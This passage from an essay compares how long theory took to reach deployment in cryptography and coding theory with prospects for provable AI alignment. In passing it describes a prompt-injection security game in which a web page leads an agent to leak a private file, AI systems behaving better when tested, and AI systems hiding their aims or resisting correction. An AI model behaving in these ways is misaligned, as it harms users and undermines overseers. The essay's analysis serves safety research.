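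This should lengthen the lag by an unknown amount. The record is little help in estimating it, because the lags for zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy are measured from the publication of the definition and leave out the earlier search for it. Census officials, for example, were swapping households' records before anyone could state how much protection that gave.

Defenders of theory can point to computation. Altair notes that in 1936 Alan Turing worked out by reasoning what a computer can do, and that much of the theory of quantum computing was developed before quantum computers existed. A critic of his post answered that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, and that we remember the elegant ideas that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Another reader replied that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that the successes of this kind of thinking have been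 very valuable. Neither counted failures, so the exchange doesn't settle how likely a search for definitions is to succeed. Turing's case suggests what success would look like. His definition turned out to be equivalent to one Alonzo Church had reached by a different route, which was good evidence that both had found the right concept. Nobody has reported a similar agreement between rival definitions of an aligned agent.

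Cryptographers defined secret messages, unforgeable signatures and zero-knowledge proofs separately, without ever defining "security" as a whole, and alignment researchers could likewise define narrower properties. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) proposes to treat AI systems as algorithms and judge them with security games, starting with what AI agents may access. An attacker in such a game might control a web page that the agent reads, and win if the agent then sends out a file that its user wanted to keep private. A proof that attackers rarely win would be useful, and it could come much sooner than a theory of alignment. But it would not cover an agent that pursues a bad goal using only the files it is allowed to access.

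### Networks that nobody designed

The designer of a polar code chooses which positions carry data, and the proof is about those choices. Developers of a neural network choose its architecture, its training data and the rule for adjusting its weights. Training then sets billions of weights, and nobody has written down the procedure the finished network follows.

The series *Pragmatic AI Safety* argues that theory has limited value in machine learning. Its second post, *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, describes deep learning as mostly engineering, with methods that come from tinkering. It cites computer vision, which researchers treated as applied mathematics in the 1980s without solving it, while training on large collections of images later worked much better. A later post adds that information security practitioners don't look for airtight guarantees, and that even RSA's security depends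 on an unproved assumption.

A commenter on the later post objected that cryptographers had made extremely valuable innovations by aiming for rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions. One of the series' authors agreed that cryptography is well suited to proofs, but gave two reasons why the field's record might not transfer. Encryption is only part of information security, since a proof about an algorithm doesn't stop a private key from leaking. Theory is also more limited in deep learning than in cryptography. The commenter accepted both points but still asked how much worse security would be without the theoretical research, because some of ARC's work uses a similar style of reasoning.

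The history of deployed cryptography supports both views. Heartbleed exposed private keys without contradicting any theorem. But ignoring theory left SSL vulnerable, because it used a padding scheme with no security proof, and theorists had defined the kind of attack that broke it several years before anyone carried one out.

Morgan Rogers, another critic of the series, draws a different lesson from the defeat of theoretical methods in machine learning. Rogers argues that learned systems won because they performed better, and that developers who want safety from theory may have to accept weaker systems that are easier to prove things about. Rogers also points out that people have used arguments to predict failures of machine-learning systems that later happened.

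Trained networks also have an advantage as objects of study. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic because "nothing about the learning process is hidden". Researchers can record every weight and every adjustment, and repeat the training with one thing changed. The obstacle to a theory is the complexity of the trained network.

I think the reply shortens the lag less than it seems to. Simon and colleagues admit that theory plays little part in daily practice, and they expect it to take considerable time to reach large language models. They hope a theory can solve their list of open problems in the next decade, but several forecasts expect automated AI research sooner than that. The theory they describe also aims at accurate average-case predictions instead of worst-case limits. Average-case analysis worked very well in coding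 theory because random noise isn't aimed at a code's weakest point. Attackers do look for weak points, and an AI system pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend might do the same.

### Can developers swap in a safety property?

Google could add Kyber to Chrome without anyone rewriting their web pages because a key exchange gives the rest of the protocol a shared secret, and the rest doesn't depend on how the two sides produced it. Whether a safety property can be changed separately like this depends on where it is implemented. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, note that alignment training changes the weights that every request passes through. An operator can replace a filter that checks requests outside the model, or set it differently for each customer, but the model behind it can still do whatever the filter blocks.

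They tested something in between by rebuilding parts of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model so that an operator can switch off some of the computation at any of 84 places, by a different amount for each user. They then searched for settings that removed knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity but kept ordinary knowledge. Combining restrictions usually strengthened them. The proof that it always does so assumes that removing more of the model never helps it answer a forbidden question, and their tests found exceptions. On questions not used in the search, the restrictions removed at most half as much hazardous knowledge as on the questions used in it, and the cybersecurity setting had the opposite of its intended effect.

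Vanagas and colleagues also proved that two restrictions can each preserve a model's usefulness but fail to preserve it when combined. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever the right answer scores higher than the best wrong one, and the right answer leads by 3 points on every test question. Two restrictions each reduce that lead by 2 points. With either one alone, the right answer still leads by 1 and the model gets every question right. With both, the right answer falls 1 point behind and the model gets every question wrong.

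Safety can fail in the same way when developers combine agents. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden result together even when neither can reach it alone. For example, if one agent can only read customer records and another can only email outsiders, together they can leak the records. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks that used several software tools included a step that needed more than one ability at once. That figure measures how often the conditions for the problem arise, not how often harm follows. Spera works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on the method, but the counterexample is simple enough for readers to check.

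Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that once language models can use a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can predict for every such agent whether it will run a program equivalent to a known dangerous one. If an agent has limited memory and time, an algorithm can answer the question, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so solving it probably takes impractically long for large systems.

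These results should lengthen the lag, since developers would have to establish the guarantee again for each new model and each new combination of tools. But they are less damaging than their titles suggest. Programmers can prove that particular programs eventually stop, even though no program can decide this for all programs. They write the code so that a proof is possible, and an agent's designers could do the same if they accepted limits on what it can do. Spera also gives a quick way to check a combination, which is to list what the agents can do, add whatever those abilities make possible together, and repeat until nothing new appears. This works if the rules for how abilities combine are complete, which nobody can promise for a language model. Cryptographers have a similar problem. The 2017 attack on Wi-Fi exploited a gap between two parts that researchers had proved secure separately.

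### No distance to a limit

Doubts about turbo codes lasted only about a year, because anyone could simulate the code, count the errors and compare the result with Shannon's limit.

An AI developer can count how often a model misbehaves in a test, but doesn't know the best achievable score or what the count implies about situations outside the test. A capable AI system might also behave better if it can tell it is being tested, whereas noise on a channel stays the same while engineers measure it. Without a reliable measure of progress, researchers could spend years on a weak method or drop a good one, so this difference should also lengthen the lag between theory and deployment.

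The best reply is that cryptographers manage without a known limit. They rate a scheme by how much computation the best known attack needs, and accept that a new attack could suddenly lower that figure. ARC also has a benchmark for its narrower problem, since it compares its estimates with random sampling. Coding theory shows, though, that a bad measure can do harm. Minimum distance and the cutoff rate held back Gallager's codes.

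### Learning from broken schemes

Cryptographers expect many designs to fail, and they try to break them in public before people depend on them. For example, when an AI model found an attack on HAWK, the scheme was still only a candidate for a standard. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explained the attack to outsiders the day after Anthropic published it, and warned that specialists might see it differently.

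Developers can repair an alignment method that fails in a weak system, but they may not get another attempt if it fails only in a system capable of hiding its aims or resisting correction. They would need far more confidence before the first serious use than AT&T needed in 1980 to protect its telephone trunks. That should lengthen the lag between theory and deployment for a careful developer. A developer racing competitors might use the method early anyway, which would make the lag look shorter without making anyone safer.

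Cryptography has irreversible failures too, since nobody can recall messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Engineers respond by adding a new scheme on top of an old one, and AI developers could likewise add a theoretical method to ordinary monitoring. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* argues more broadly that the fields are alike because both face intelligent opponents and benefit from outside scrutiny. It describes Christiano's proposal that a "red team" search for simulated situations where a model would fail disastrously. Developers would add each failure to the training and repeat until the team finds no more.

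The attack on the post-quantum scheme SIKE exposed a flaw in the design itself, so people stopped using it. Training a model on its failures, by contrast, may correct those cases but leave the cause in place, and without a definition of alignment it is hard to tell whether the cause is gone.

*Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* also cites an argument that a formally secure system stays secure however intelligent the attacker is. As long as the attacker stays within the model, that is true of the one-time pad and of software that provably matches its specification, but most cryptography relies on nobody having found a faster algorithm for breaking it. If future AI systems are much better at mathematics than the people who vetted an assumption, years of failed human attacks will be weaker evidence that the assumption is sound.

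### A few laboratories instead of a world standard

The median of seven years from a practical construction to its first use is probably an overestimate for alignment. HTTPS could spread only as website owners adopted it, and polar codes had to wait for a standards vote. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, and one that had a practical alignment method could start using it within months and deploy it to every customer.

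Some theory has already reached AI developers this way. Simon and colleagues list mathematical rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones, and formulas for deciding how to spend a computing budget. Developers had a reason to adopt these because they save money on trial runs. A safety method may instead add expense or reduce performance. Google could train VaultGemma with a differential privacy guarantee without waiting for a standard, but few companies would accept the resulting loss of performance in their main product.

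Fast adoption by one company also protects fewer people than it did in cryptography. An encrypted connection protects the two people using it even if everyone else's messages are unencrypted, but a careful AI company's customers are still exposed to what a careless company's system does. Protecting everyone would require competitors to reach an agreement and outsiders to be able to check that they keep it, which could bring back much of the delay that standards caused.

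### Were the precedents theory-first?

*ML Theory with bad drawings* (2021) distinguishes theory that proves in advance that something is possible or impossible from theory that explains what experiments have already found. The usual precedents for theory-first alignment include both kinds, and in most of them people started using the method before the theory was complete.

| Case | Theory available then | What was missing |
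|---|---|---|
| Reed-Solomon codes on Voyager, 1977 | An exact guarantee and a fast decoder | Nothing essential |
| Public-key products, about 1980 | Key exchange and RSA | Definitions of secure encryption and signatures |
| Turbo codes, 1993 | Shannon's limit as a target | An explanation of why they worked |
| Zcash, 2016 | A definition and a practical construction | A security proof for the exact version in use |
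| Choice of polar codes for 5G, 2016 | A capacity proof for a simple decoder | A capacity proof for the list decoder |
| Census tables, 2021 | A definition and a way to meet it | An accepted way to choose epsilon |

Vaikuntanathan's phrase "theory first" therefore describes how cryptographers do research now better than it describes how their earliest products reached customers. Theory still helped even where it was incomplete. For example, researchers could judge how good turbo codes were by comparing them with Shannon's limit.

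People used public-key cryptography while researchers were still completing its theory. If alignment can develop the same way, with an unfinished theory improving real systems, the lags measured from a possibility result may be too pessimistic. But Wentworth argues that a misaligned AI would leave no time to repair the theory. Anyone who accepts this argument needs precedents in which the guarantee was complete before the first use. Of the six cases in the table, only the Reed-Solomon code on Voyager clearly qualifies, and it took 17 years.
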